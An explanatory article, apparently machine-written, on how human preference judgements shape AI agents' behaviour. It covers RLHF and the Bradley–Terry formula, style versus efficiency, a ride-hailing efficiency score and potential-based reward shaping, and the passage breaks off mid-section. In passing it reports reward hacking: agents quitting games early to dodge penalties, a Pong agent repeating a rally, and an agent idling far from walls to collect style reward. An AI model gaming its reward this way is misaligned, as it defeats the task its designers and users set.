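# When evaluators disagree about how an AI agent should behave: style, efficiency and the limits of a single trade-off

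## Agents, rewards and human judgements

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions to complete a task: it plays a game, drives a car, or works through someone's problem over several messages. People who judge the same agent often agree that it finished the task and still disagree about how it should have gone about it. Take a parent who wants a daily tablet limit for a seven-year-old, enforced automatically when the time is up. One agent asks about the device before it gives any steps. Another gives steps for several devices straight away and asks nothing. (The example comes from *AGENTHABIT* (2026) by Song, Yang and colleagues, a comparison of how language-model agents go about everyday tasks.)

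Suppose that both agents' help is equally useful, but two parents rank the agents in opposite order. One parent liked being asked questions because the advice then fitted the family's tablet. The other wanted the task done before dinner and saw each question as a delay. These parents are invented, since Song and colleagues used a simulated user and surveyed no parents, but the disagreement is an ordinary one and neither parent is mistaken. Whether one setting of an agent can serve them both depends largely on how the agent gets that setting, which is mostly determined by rewards and the people whose judgements those rewards are based on.

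### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, an agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. For the tablet agent, the state is the conversation so far, and the actions include asking the parent a question, searching the web and delivering an answer. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the opening request to the last message.

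A reward is a number that the training set-up attaches to a step to mark how good it was. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return. In the standard notation, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later rewards may count for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the first counts as 7.29, so discounting alone favours finishing early.

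Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. "Expected" means averaged over chance, because the same policy can produce many different trajectories. In one common family of algorithms, the computer runs the current policy, collects trajectories and their returns, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more probable. It then repeats the process with the new policy, often for thousands of hours of simulated experience.

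A small change in the reward can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a designer gives the tablet agent 10 points when the limit works and subtracts 1 point for every question to the parent, with no discounting. A policy that asks two questions and always succeeds has an expected return of 8. A policy that asks nothing and succeeds seven times in ten has an expected return of 7, so training pushes towards asking. If the designer subtracts 2 points per question instead, the first policy's expected return falls to 6 and training pushes towards not asking. The algorithm does not check whether either penalty matches how much the questions bother the parent.

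### Why developers turn to human judgements

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but for most useful behaviour somebody has to write it, which is hard to do well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what that formula would be. A simple approximation can go wrong because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well under the formula, including behaviour its writer didn't intend. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid a penalty.

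A person can instead demonstrate the behaviour, and an algorithm either copies it or works out a reward that would explain it. But some behaviour is too difficult for a person to demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

Recognising good behaviour is much easier than programming or demonstrating it. Someone who could neither program a backflip nor perform one can still tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Lecture 8*, part of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert makes the same point about language models: people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. He also says developers use such judgements where there is no right answer to check against, such as when deciding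 which of two explanations is clearer or which of two tones is kinder. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can often verify the result and assign the reward. Questions about how an agent should help, like the one the two parents disagree about, are much harder to settle that way.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgements into an agent's behaviour. Its statistical core dates from 1952, and the idea of learning an agent's objective from comparisons dates from around 2011. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to large neural networks in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later adapted it to language models. The method has three steps.

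An evaluator is a person whose judgements developers use to train or rank an agent. The evaluator compares two pieces of behaviour and marks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, these were video clips one to two seconds long. The evaluator could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared, in which case the pair was discarded. Judgements took three to five seconds on average. With a language model, the evaluator compares two answers to the same request.

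Christiano and colleagues used comparisons rather than scores because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores for the simulated robots, though neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

The labels are still human judgements. People make them under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Two reasonable evaluators may also disagree.

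**Fit a reward model.** A few hundred or a few thousand comparisons are far too few to steer training directly, since the algorithm needs a reward for every step of every attempt. So developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how good a behaviour is in the eyes of the evaluators. It gives each trajectory a score, in the 2017 version by scoring the single steps and adding them up. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers one option:

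P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have the same score, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point more, it gives 73%, and if A scores two points more, it gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting uses the same formula to estimate the scores from people's choices. The training algorithm adjusts the scores until those choices are as probable as possible under the model. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model currently scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the evaluator chose A and 1.31 when the evaluator chose B. In the second case, the algorithm moves the two scores closer together. If A wins 73 of 100 such comparisons, the gap that fits best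 is almost exactly one point.

Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether evaluators found both options excellent or both dreadful. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that evaluators answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

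Reinforcement learning then **optimises the policy** as before, using the reward model's scores in place of a hand-written reward. The policy can learn behaviour that the reward model overrates. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. To address this, they had evaluators compare the agent's new behaviour throughout training and used those judgements to update the reward model.

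Developers of language models usually add a brake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the current form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. Training starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and the quantity to maximise is

expected score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved away from the old ones (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant β sets how hard the brake works. The best policy under this rule takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales so that everything adds up to one.

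In the tablet case, the trained agent's behaviour depends heavily on β. If the starting model asks first half the time and answers at once half the time, and the reward model scores asking one point higher, the trained agent asks in 73% of conversations with β = 1 and in more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. The judgements are the same in both cases. A developer who picks a small β to give the score more weight therefore gets an agent that almost always asks, even though the evaluators only leaned towards asking.

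The method needs little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, the 2017 agents did nearly as well on the simulated robot tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Direct preference optimisation, one of the newer variants, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, but as Liu and colleagues explain, it relies on the same 1952 Bradley–Terry formula. The original method is also still used outside language models. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for autonomous vehicles, annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two driving trajectories, and the reward model learns from those choices with the same formula.

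### One score for everyone

The formula contains r_A and r_B but no term for the person choosing. In its usual form, it assumes that all evaluators share one score function. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the comparison follows the same probability model whoever provides the label. Evaluators may still give different answers to the same question, but the model treats these differences as chance.

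The two parents don't fit this description. Asking first has the higher score for one and the lower score for the other, so no single pair of scores can represent both. Some versions of the formula multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each evaluator, which gives careless judges less influence. These versions still assume that everyone is trying to read off the same scores, but a parent in a hurry has different scores from a parent with time to talk, rather than a less reliable reading of the same ones.

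Pooling everyone's comparisons doesn't avoid the assumption either. It produces one score whose meaning depends on who judged and how often, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating that score as a neutral "human preference".

### Who does the judging

So it matters who the evaluators are, and the word covers people in quite different positions.

The designer builds the agent and decides what it is for. In the 2017 experiments the researchers themselves judged the backflips. They also trained an agent in the racing game Enduro to stay level with the other cars, using about 1,300 of their own comparisons. In both cases the people who chose the goal also judged the behaviour, so it is fairly harmless to assume one shared score function.

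Paid annotators judge on the designer's behalf, so the designer's wishes reach the agent through the instructions the annotators receive. For their standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, described each task to them in one or two sentences, and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. In one task, they told the contractors to favour clips in which a four-legged robot was "standing upright". The agent learned better than it did from automatic labels based on the true reward, apparently because of that hint.

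Instructions don't fully convey what a designer wants. Kaufmann and colleagues describe early language-model work by Ziegler and colleagues in which evaluators chose among four options, so random choice would give 25% agreement. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In a later project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues reached 77% agreement between researchers and labellers through detailed instructions, regular contact and feedback on the labellers' work. The higher agreement is useful to a designer who wants to reproduce the team's own standards, but it is weaker evidence of what people outside the team would like, because the labellers had been coached towards the researchers' view.

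End users judge the agent while they need something from it. Lambert lists several ways their opinions get into the data: ChatGPT shows some users two answers side by side, other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a public site called Arena lets visitors vote between models. He leaves open whether labels from paid annotators carry over to end users at all. There is some reason to doubt that they do in the tablet case, because an annotator comparing the two conversations reads the clarifying question in a second or two and doesn't have to get up and find out which tablet it is.

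Bystanders, such as the child or a cyclist next to an automated car, are affected by what the agent does without having asked it for anything. They become evaluators only if somebody asks for their opinion, which none of the three steps requires.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the method doesn't specify whose preferences an agent should follow. A developer could try to address this by ranking the roles, for example by placing end users above annotators, or designers above both. This would settle some conflicts, but not the one between the two parents, since both are end users who made the same request.

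## What counts as style and what counts as efficiency

The two parents' disagreement about the agent's question can be described in terms of efficiency and style. Efficiency means completing the task quickly, in few steps or with little effort from the user. Style means how the agent completes the task when several ways would work.

The last part of the definition of style matters because an agent that leaves the tablet unlocked at bedtime has failed at its task, not done it in a relaxed style. Anyone discussing style therefore has to define success first. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), which describes game characters with adjustable behaviour, fixes a core task, such as defeating an enemy, and treats the choice of weapon as style. The training score has a task reward for completing the task well and a style reward for doing it in the wanted manner, so an agent can gain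 on one and lose on the other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) reports separate scores for task performance and for keeping to a requested style. When training prioritised task performance, the agents did their tasks better but kept to the style less well.

Style in this sense includes how an agent works as well as its tone of voice. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) compared 60 pairs of agents that repair software. The agents in each pair ran inside the same surrounding program and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The researchers used six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions, the share of actions spent searching and reading, and how often they ran tests. Every pair differed clearly on at least two measures,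 and 58 pairs differed on at least three. Chance doesn't explain this well, because when the researchers split one agent's repeated attempts into two halves and compared them, they found differences on three or more measures less than 1% of the time. Two agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, but in some of the cases the researchers examined more closely, large differences remained on tasks that both agents solved in every attempt.

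The two definitions overlap because every manner of working takes some amount of time, and speed can be a matter of style. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, 2023) describes a way for users to adjust an agent's movements by naming what should change, such as softness, step size or speed. Walking slowly is the right style for an animated character who should look tired, but it is inefficient for a delivery robot with a customer waiting at the door.

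### Waste to one evaluator, care to another

An evaluator can test a doubtful case by imagining the trajectory without a single act and its consequences. If they would rank this version higher, they consider the act wasteful, and if they would rank it lower, they consider the act worth doing, perhaps as a precaution or for its own sake. Two evaluators may reach different answers about the same act.

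Almost everyone would call some clarifying questions a waste. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, describes an airport pickup in which the user twice told the agent to handle things itself and the agent asked for the same address three times. In the tablet case, though, the answer would change the agent's advice, and whether the question is worth an interruption depends partly on how much trouble it would be for the parent to pick the right instructions from a list covering several devices.

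A second check of a booking is a harder case, because evaluators can disagree about it even when they care only about speed. In an invented example, an agent looks up the pickup point again before booking, which takes ten seconds and catches a wrong pickup point once in fifty trips. A passenger who would lose twenty minutes by waiting at the wrong entrance saves 24 seconds per trip on average, so the check is worth the time. A passenger who would lose only five minutes saves six seconds on average and would be slightly better off without it. Both passengers have the same information and want to arrive early, and they differ only in how long a mistake would delay them.

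Step counts don't settle such cases. Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and at a much higher one. The agent took 54.4 actions per task at the higher setting, up from 31.3, and much of the increase was exploration and reading. It also inspected the state of its work after its last edit in 66.8% of attempts, up from 12.7%. Evaluators may see the agent at the higher setting as slower or as more careful, depending on whether they pay for each action or have to answer for the code.

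Disagreements about long explanations can't always be reduced to time saved or lost. If the agent has already booked the right car, a three-paragraph explanation of its choice won't affect when the car arrives. A passenger may still want the explanation, either to justify the expense to an employer or because they like to understand what the agent did. Better data on error rates could bring two people closer to agreeing on whether a booking needs a second check, but it would do little to settle a disagreement about the explanation.

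So evaluators draw the line between style and efficiency in different places, and where they draw it also depends on how the task is defined. If the parent asked for "a limit that works on our tablet", asking which tablet they have is part of the task, but it is an extra if they asked for general instructions.

### The dimensions of style

A developer who wants to give an agent a different style needs to know what there is to change. Song and colleagues approached this from the bottom up. They ran eight models three times on each of 17 everyday tasks, which gave 408 trajectories. Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading them, and three language models read them as well. Between them they proposed 716 ways in which the agents differed, and the team merged these into 23 axes. Each axis has a fixed set of labels and a rule for choosing among them. Six of the axes, with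 their labels slightly shortened and the "not applicable" label left out, are:

| Axis | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| When the agent asks the user something | only before its first real answer; only after; both; never |
| What it does when information is missing | asks and waits; answers and asks; states an assumption; assumes silently; leaves that part out |
| How it checks its first result | with a tool; with visible working; claims a check without showing it; no visible check |
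| Depth of the reasons it gives | none; brief; thorough |
| Number of web searches | 0; 1–3; 4–8; 9 or more |
| Decorative symbols | none; a few; throughout |

The clarifying question, the second check and the long explanation each have an axis here. The number of web searches could just as well be listed as an efficiency measure.

The axes mostly vary independently. Averaged over all pairs of axes, knowing an agent's label on one axis removed only 3.4% of the uncertainty about its label on the other. A few pairs are strongly related, such as how often an agent searches the web and when it does so. Because most are not, a request like "be more careful" could mean more questions, more checks, more sources or more warnings, and an agent that does one of these a lot may do very little of the others.

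Song and colleagues then profiled 18 models on 86 new tasks, again with three attempts per task. When information was missing, the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while the Qwen models and Google's models more often filled the gap without saying so. GPT and Gemma models often finished without running any code, while Claude and Qwen models often ran code both before and after their first real answer. These habits are fairly stable. About 90% of the time, a model's profile on half of the tasks was closer to its own profile on the other half than to any other model's.

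A language model assigned the labels for these profiles, so their accuracy depends on how well it read the trajectories. To check the labels, three people labelled 17 trajectories on all 23 axes. The chosen judge model matched the majority in 83.5% of the cases where there was one. Any two of the people agreed in only about 63% of cases, and all three agreed in 47%. On another set of trajectories, three different judge models also agreed moderately well, scoring 0.72 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These disagreements were about what the agent had done, so two evaluators may differ over whether an agent checked its work even before they consider whether they wanted it to.

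To find out whether prompting can change an agent's style, Song and colleagues took two sizes of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and instructed each to adopt its rarest behaviour on one axis at a time. Averaged over the 23 axes, the rate of the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. The average hides large differences:

| Instruction to the larger model | Before | After |
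|---|---|---|
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 16.5% | 98.4% |
| Ask the user questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3% | 52.7% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Give sources for all important claims | 4.1% | 6.6% |

The averages are a poor guide to how well ordinary requests would work, because some of the rarest behaviours, such as producing no answer at all, are ones hardly anybody would ask for. The instructions also had side effects, with behaviour on the other 22 axes shifting about a third as much as on the targeted axis, though part of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

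Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, had less effect. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, whose profile was the furthest from its own. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two models show every label equally often. The similarity was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after training Gemma to imitate Opus, and 0.607 after direct preference optimisation with Opus trajectories marked as better than Gemma's own. Neither change was statistically significant. The experiment used only 258 Opus trajectories and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so a developer with more data might well get further. The result suggests that training on a modest number of another model's trajectories isn't enough to give an agent that model's style.

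None of these figures measures what users prefer. Each axis runs from one behaviour to another, and neither end is labelled as better. Song and colleagues mention one traveller who wants a few quick suggestions and another who wants a detailed report with sources. A profile could help each of them choose a model if they already know which kind of answer they want.

### A formula for efficiency

Efficiency has several dimensions too. An agent can use up the user's attention by sending messages that need reading and answering. It can also use up computing time and money by looking things up and calling other software. Using less of one often means using more of the other. For example, an agent that looks up the passenger's home address doesn't have to ask for it.

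Han and colleagues, who work at the ride-hailing company Didi, tried to quantify each kind of effort. In their benchmark of 58 Chinese-language tasks, an agent talks to a simulated passenger and uses 26 tools, including ones for finding addresses, estimating travel times and changing bookings. They count turns (messages the agent sends to the passenger) and tool calls.

Failed attempts score zero, however short they were. Otherwise, an agent could get a high efficiency score by giving up early. Han and colleagues use a panel of three language models to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Each model judges the attempt three times and its majority verdict counts. An attempt passes if at least two models pass it. A person who judged 75 attempts without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with them on 90.7% of the attempts.

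Successful attempts then have to be compared with some reasonable amount of effort, because a trip with four stops needs more messages than a ride home. Han and colleagues had annotators do each task themselves, with the same tools and the same simulated passenger, and took the median number of calls and turns as the task's reference floors. On average the floors are 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns. Only effort above a floor counts against an agent, and an agent that stays below it gains nothing extra. The score is

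U = success × λ_tool^(excess calls) × λ_turn^(excess turns)

where success is 1 or 0, and each λ is the fraction of the score that remains after one more excess call or turn.

The values of λ come from human judgements. Annotators read two successful attempts at the same task and chose the more efficient one, or called it a tie. Han and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry formula to 320 such judgements on 44 of the tasks and estimated λ_tool = 0.8838 and λ_turn = 0.7829, so an excess call lowers the score by about 12% and an excess turn by about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, where penalties add up, the penalty for an excess turn is 2.01 times that for an excess call, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96.

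In one of the tasks, a passenger needs a ride with three stops for errands and then a trip to the airport. Qwen 3.7 Max completed it with 16 calls and 11 turns, where the floors were 12 and 5. That leaves 4 excess calls and 6 excess turns:

U = 1 × 0.8838⁴ × 0.7829⁶ ≈ 0.610 × 0.230 ≈ 0.14

A benchmark that counts only successes would give this attempt full marks, even though the agent asked again for a flight number after the passenger had told it to decide, and it cancelled and rebooked the first leg.

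The airport pickup with the repeated address question had 1 excess call and 7 excess turns, and scored 0.16. In a ride to a McDonald's, another agent made 18 excess calls but took no excess turns. Five of those calls were searches for the wrong place, made when the agent already had the destination. That attempt scored 0.11, the lowest of the three. A passenger might well prefer the McDonald's ride, because it involved no extra questions to answer and the passenger may not have noticed the searches. If the searches made the passenger wait, the low score looks more reasonable, but the formula doesn't include waiting time. It also leaves out money, tone and any reasoning the agent doesn't show.

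The score shows differences that success rates don't. MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 24 models, at 87.4%, but ranked tenth on efficiency. That rank is approximate, because neighbouring ranks are too close to separate statistically. On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues held out for testing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded 88.1% of the time, but their successful attempts scored an average of 0.80 and 0.69 respectively.

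### How well the formula predicts human judgements

Han and colleagues tested the fitted penalties on 80 new comparisons from those 14 tasks. The annotator had a preference in 75 of them, and preferred the attempt with the higher U in 59 (78.7%). An equal-weight sum of excess calls and excess turns predicted 58 of the 75 preferences correctly (77.3%), and a rule based on turns, with calls used only to break ties, predicted 60.

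The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether a turn should count twice as much as a call. The two ways of counting agree on most pairs, and give opposite answers only when one agent makes more than one but fewer than about two extra calls for each turn it saves. The evidence for the ratio is the original fit, whose interval stays above 1. Han and colleagues prefer their formula to the turns-first rule because its scores can be averaged over tasks, which is a sensible reason but a practical one.

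The formula's accuracy also varies a great deal with the kind of pair. Where the two attempts differed in excess turns, it predicted the choice 90.6% of the time. It was right in all 41 pairs that differed by more than three turns, but in only 7 of the 12 that differed by one to three. This roughly matches the fitted penalties, which give the shorter attempt only a 56% chance of being preferred when the difference is one excess turn and a 92% chance when it is ten.

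Where only the tool calls differed, the formula did no better than chance. In 11 of these 22 pairs the annotator preferred the attempt with fewer calls, and in the other 11 the attempt with more. This mainly shows that the same sort of extra call was welcome in one conversation and wasteful in another. It is not good evidence that people are evenly divided between those who like thorough agents and those who like quick ones, because most of the labels came from one annotator.

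Han and colleagues re-examined the 11 pairs in which the annotator preferred the agent that made more calls, and concluded that in every pair the extra calls were mostly useful checking. In one pair, the passenger had asked for a male driver and a smoke-free car, and then changed the time of the trip. The agent that made 5 calls dropped these requests, while the one that made 10 applied them again to both bookings. In another pair, which involved a sightseeing trip with several stops, the preferred agent made 28 calls to the other's 20, and used 18 of them to check travel times before choosing a route. The success gate isn't perfect, since both attempts in the first pair passed it even though many passengers would say the shorter one hadn't finished the job.

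A second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's answers, judged 23 pairs that differed only in calls, and the two agreed on 78.3% of them. The formula matched the first annotator on 52.2% and the second on 60.9%, so the two annotators had found something in the conversations that the counts don't contain. They agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in turns. Their disagreement over calls may reflect different views of what is worth checking, but two people and 23 pairs are too few to tell.

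These annotators were interns and employees aged 18 to 35, not passengers, and they read finished transcripts as part of their job. Han and colleagues told them to ignore tone, politeness and style and look only for avoidable detours. That was a reasonable way to isolate efficiency, but it means the ratio of 2.01 mostly describes how one reader of Chinese ride-hailing transcripts judged waste. Han and colleagues caution against treating the weights as general. Training an agent to raise U would encourage it to skip questions, including some that would have made a passenger more comfortable without changing whether the trip counted as a success. Han and colleagues warn about this pressure and recommend using the score alongside measures of safety, user control and satisfaction.

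## How one weight trades style against efficiency

Han and colleagues' penalties set an exchange rate between messages and tool calls, and they left style out on purpose. A developer who wants an agent to have a certain style also needs an exchange rate between style and efficiency, because reinforcement learning works to raise a single number. The usual way to get that number is a weighted sum:

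total reward = A × style reward + B × task reward

Only the ratio of A to B affects which behaviour is best, since doubling both simply doubles every total. If the task reward is minus one point per second, the sum ranks behaviours in the same order as

score = style − k × seconds

where k = B/A. The trade-off weight says how much efficiency the agent may give up for a unit of style, which here is 1/k seconds. With k = 0.5, for example, an agent gains by taking a slower route if it gets at least one extra point of style for every two extra seconds.

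### An agent that dragged along the walls

In 2021, a small team tried to make this sum usable for video game designers. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the test case, an agent that has to get round two walls to reach a goal. The team first rewarded the agent only for approaching the goal quickly, and it learned the shortest path, bumping into the walls and dragging along them. This would look wrong in a game character, so the researchers, who played the designer's part themselves, wanted a more central path like one a human player might take.

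A hand-written penalty for being close to a wall can push the path too far from it. The penalty also doesn't quite describe the goal, because the researchers wanted the agent to move in a certain manner, not just stay far from the walls. They therefore learned a style reward for each state from comparisons of short segments of movement, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but started with an agent that could already do the task.

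The agent reached the desired behaviour after 50 comparisons, far fewer than the 900 used for the backflip, but it only had to change how it moved. The researchers also used its average distance from the nearest wall to check whether it had learned the style, so a short formula could come close to measuring the style in this test. They expect richer styles and environments to need more comparisons. They hadn't yet run a user study, so the result doesn't show whether working designers could use the method.

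A and B still had to be chosen after the style reward was learned. With too little weight on style, the agent's behaviour didn't visibly change. With too much, it moved to the point farthest from the walls and never went to the goal. It stayed there because it received the style reward at every step. Suppose the best spot gives one style point per second and k is 0.5. Each second of waiting there then adds half a point to the total, and reaching the goal would stop these gains. Finding a ratio between these extremes meant changing it slightly and retraining, which took hours each time.

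### A safeguard that should have removed the style

The team tried to protect the task with potential-based reward shaping. Shaping adds rewards that help an agent learn, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal, but the agent may collect these rewards and neglect the task. In an example from Microsoft Research, a racer who earns a reward for crossing the finish line keeps stepping back and forth over it.

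Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a remedy in 1999, which is to charge the agent for leaving a good state as well as paying it for arriving. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to the next state s′ earns the extra reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The racer now loses on the way back what it gained on the way over.

The same cancellation happens along a whole route. With γ = 1, suppose the potential is the distance from the nearest wall, which is 1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A central route might pass through potentials 1, 3, 4 and 0, giving extra rewards of +2, +1 and −4, which total −1. A route along the wall might pass through 1, 0, 0 and 0, giving extra rewards of −1, 0 and 0, which also total −1. Every route from this start to this goal gets the same total, so the extra reward can't change which route is best.

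Ng, Harada and Russell proved in general that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for a task unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that this holds for the whole set of best policies. If two routes are equally fast, the more stylish one doesn't get a higher shaped return. The second half of the theorem, given in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is that any extra reward without this form can lead the agent away from the best policy in at least one task.

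Microsoft Research correctly explains that shaping preserves the best policy for the original task, and for the navigation agent that policy drags along the walls. Yet it also reports that training with shaping was more successful at both keeping task rewards high and showing the desired style. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) write in *Acting with Style*, a workshop paper on the same project, that shaping doesn't change the resulting behaviour but makes it much easier to reach. If they mean the behaviour that the weighted sum of style and task would produce, the theorem doesn't support them, because it shows that shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward alone.

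Part of the confusion may come from conflicting descriptions of what shaping rewards. Microsoft Research describes it as rewarding the agent for being in a state, not for moving into it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* says the opposite: the potential-based form rewards improvement in a quality, while an ordinary added reward depends on its current level. A designer who wants the whole path to be central cares about the level.

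The agent may have shown the style because training stopped before it had fully optimised its behaviour. For algorithms that learn to estimate the return from each action, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates already include the potential. The style reward would then act as a starting assumption that experience gradually corrects. This helps when the potential points towards success. In an example from Brown University, a cart has to balance a pole and only crashes are penalised, so a potential based on the pole's tilt helps the learner find out early that tipping is bad. But when the potential rewards style, further training would tend to remove the style the designer asked for.

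The discount factor offers another explanation. Microsoft Research describes the method as subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current total, without mentioning γ. If the code did exactly that, each step added

S(s′) − S(s) = [γ·S(s′) − S(s)] + (1 − γ)·S(s′)

where S is the style reward. The part in square brackets is true shaping and doesn't affect the best policy. The rest is an ordinary style reward with a small weight, 1% of the original if γ = 0.99. That would account for both observations, since a small enough A lets the agent move away from the walls without abandoning the goal. It would also mean that the safeguard worked mainly by shrinking A.

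The published results don't show which explanation is right. But exact shaping can't be the full explanation if the team also used it in its later experiments. The agents there gave up task reward to keep their distance from the walls, and adding a potential-based reward wouldn't make that the best policy.

### A route that no weight selects

A weighted sum has a further limitation that careful tuning can't remove. Take three invented routes through a level:

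| Route | Time | Style | Score at k = 0.5 | Score at k = 0.875 | Score at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 s | 2 | −3 | −6.75 | −13 |
| Middle | 15 s | 5 | −2.5 | −8.125 | −17.5 |
| Central | 18 s | 9 | 0 | −6.75 | −18 |

Middle beats Direct only if k is below 0.6, because it scores 3 points higher on style but takes 5 seconds longer. It beats Central only if k is above 1.33, because it is 3 seconds faster but scores 4 points lower on style. No k meets both conditions, so Middle is never the best route. As k rises, the best route switches from Central straight to Direct at 0.875, where the two tie and Middle is well behind.

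Neither of the other routes is both faster and more stylish than Middle, so Middle isn't an obviously bad choice. Economists call the set of options that no alternative beats on both counts the Pareto front. On a graph of style against time, a straight line from Direct to Central passes through a style of 6.375 at 15 seconds, and Middle lies below it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that where the front curves inwards, no linear weighting favours the options there. If Middle had a style score of 7, it would lie above the line, and any k between about 0.67 and 1 would select it.

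The instruction "best style within 15 seconds" selects Middle without difficulty. Central is too slow, and Middle has more style than Direct.

An agent could also choose its route at random. If it takes Direct three times in eight and Central the other five, it averages 15 seconds and a style score of 6.375, which makes it as fast as Middle and more stylish. But the Central runs take 18 seconds each. A designer who needs the character at a door before a scene starts can't use this policy, because a quick arrival in one run doesn't make up for a late one in another. For a delivery robot with a daily quota, the average might be all that matters, and the random policy would be the better choice.

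*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the best policy has to be random. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If the agent chooses between its two available moves by a fair coin toss, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

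The agent does not reliably learn this under any fixed set of weights. If one region gives more reward than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less rewarding one. If both give more than the base, it does best by staying in one region permanently. If both give less, it returns to the base after every visit and spends half its time there. If all three places give the same reward, every policy gets the same score, including policies that ignore one region.

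### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Even where a suitable weight exists, it is hard to interpret. Aytemiz and colleagues ask what a designer should understand by a style reward twice as large as the task reward. The answer depends on the units. If the developer records time in minutes instead of seconds, k has to be 60 times as large to produce the same behaviour.

A style reward learned from comparisons makes this worse. If all the clips that evaluators compare have the same length, the network could add one point to every second's score without changing its predicted choices. But a slower route would then collect more of these points in total, which has the same effect as lowering k by 1.

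*Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on robots, notes that designers have to tune both the separate rewards and their weights, and that there is no systematic procedure for doing so. Developers still choose fixed weights, sometimes with a clear rationale. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information. It scores the final answer from 0 to 1, then adds a bonus of 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right material, which also runs from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a worthless one, but the bonus can reverse the order of closer ones. An answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75 in total and beats an answer that scores 0.6 with no search progress. To see how much this mattered, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved trajectories and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers.

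The Microsoft team replaced the ratio with a threshold, the lowest task reward the designer will accept. An automatic scheduler then adjusts the style weight during training:

style weight = maximum × (current task reward − threshold) / (starting task reward − threshold)

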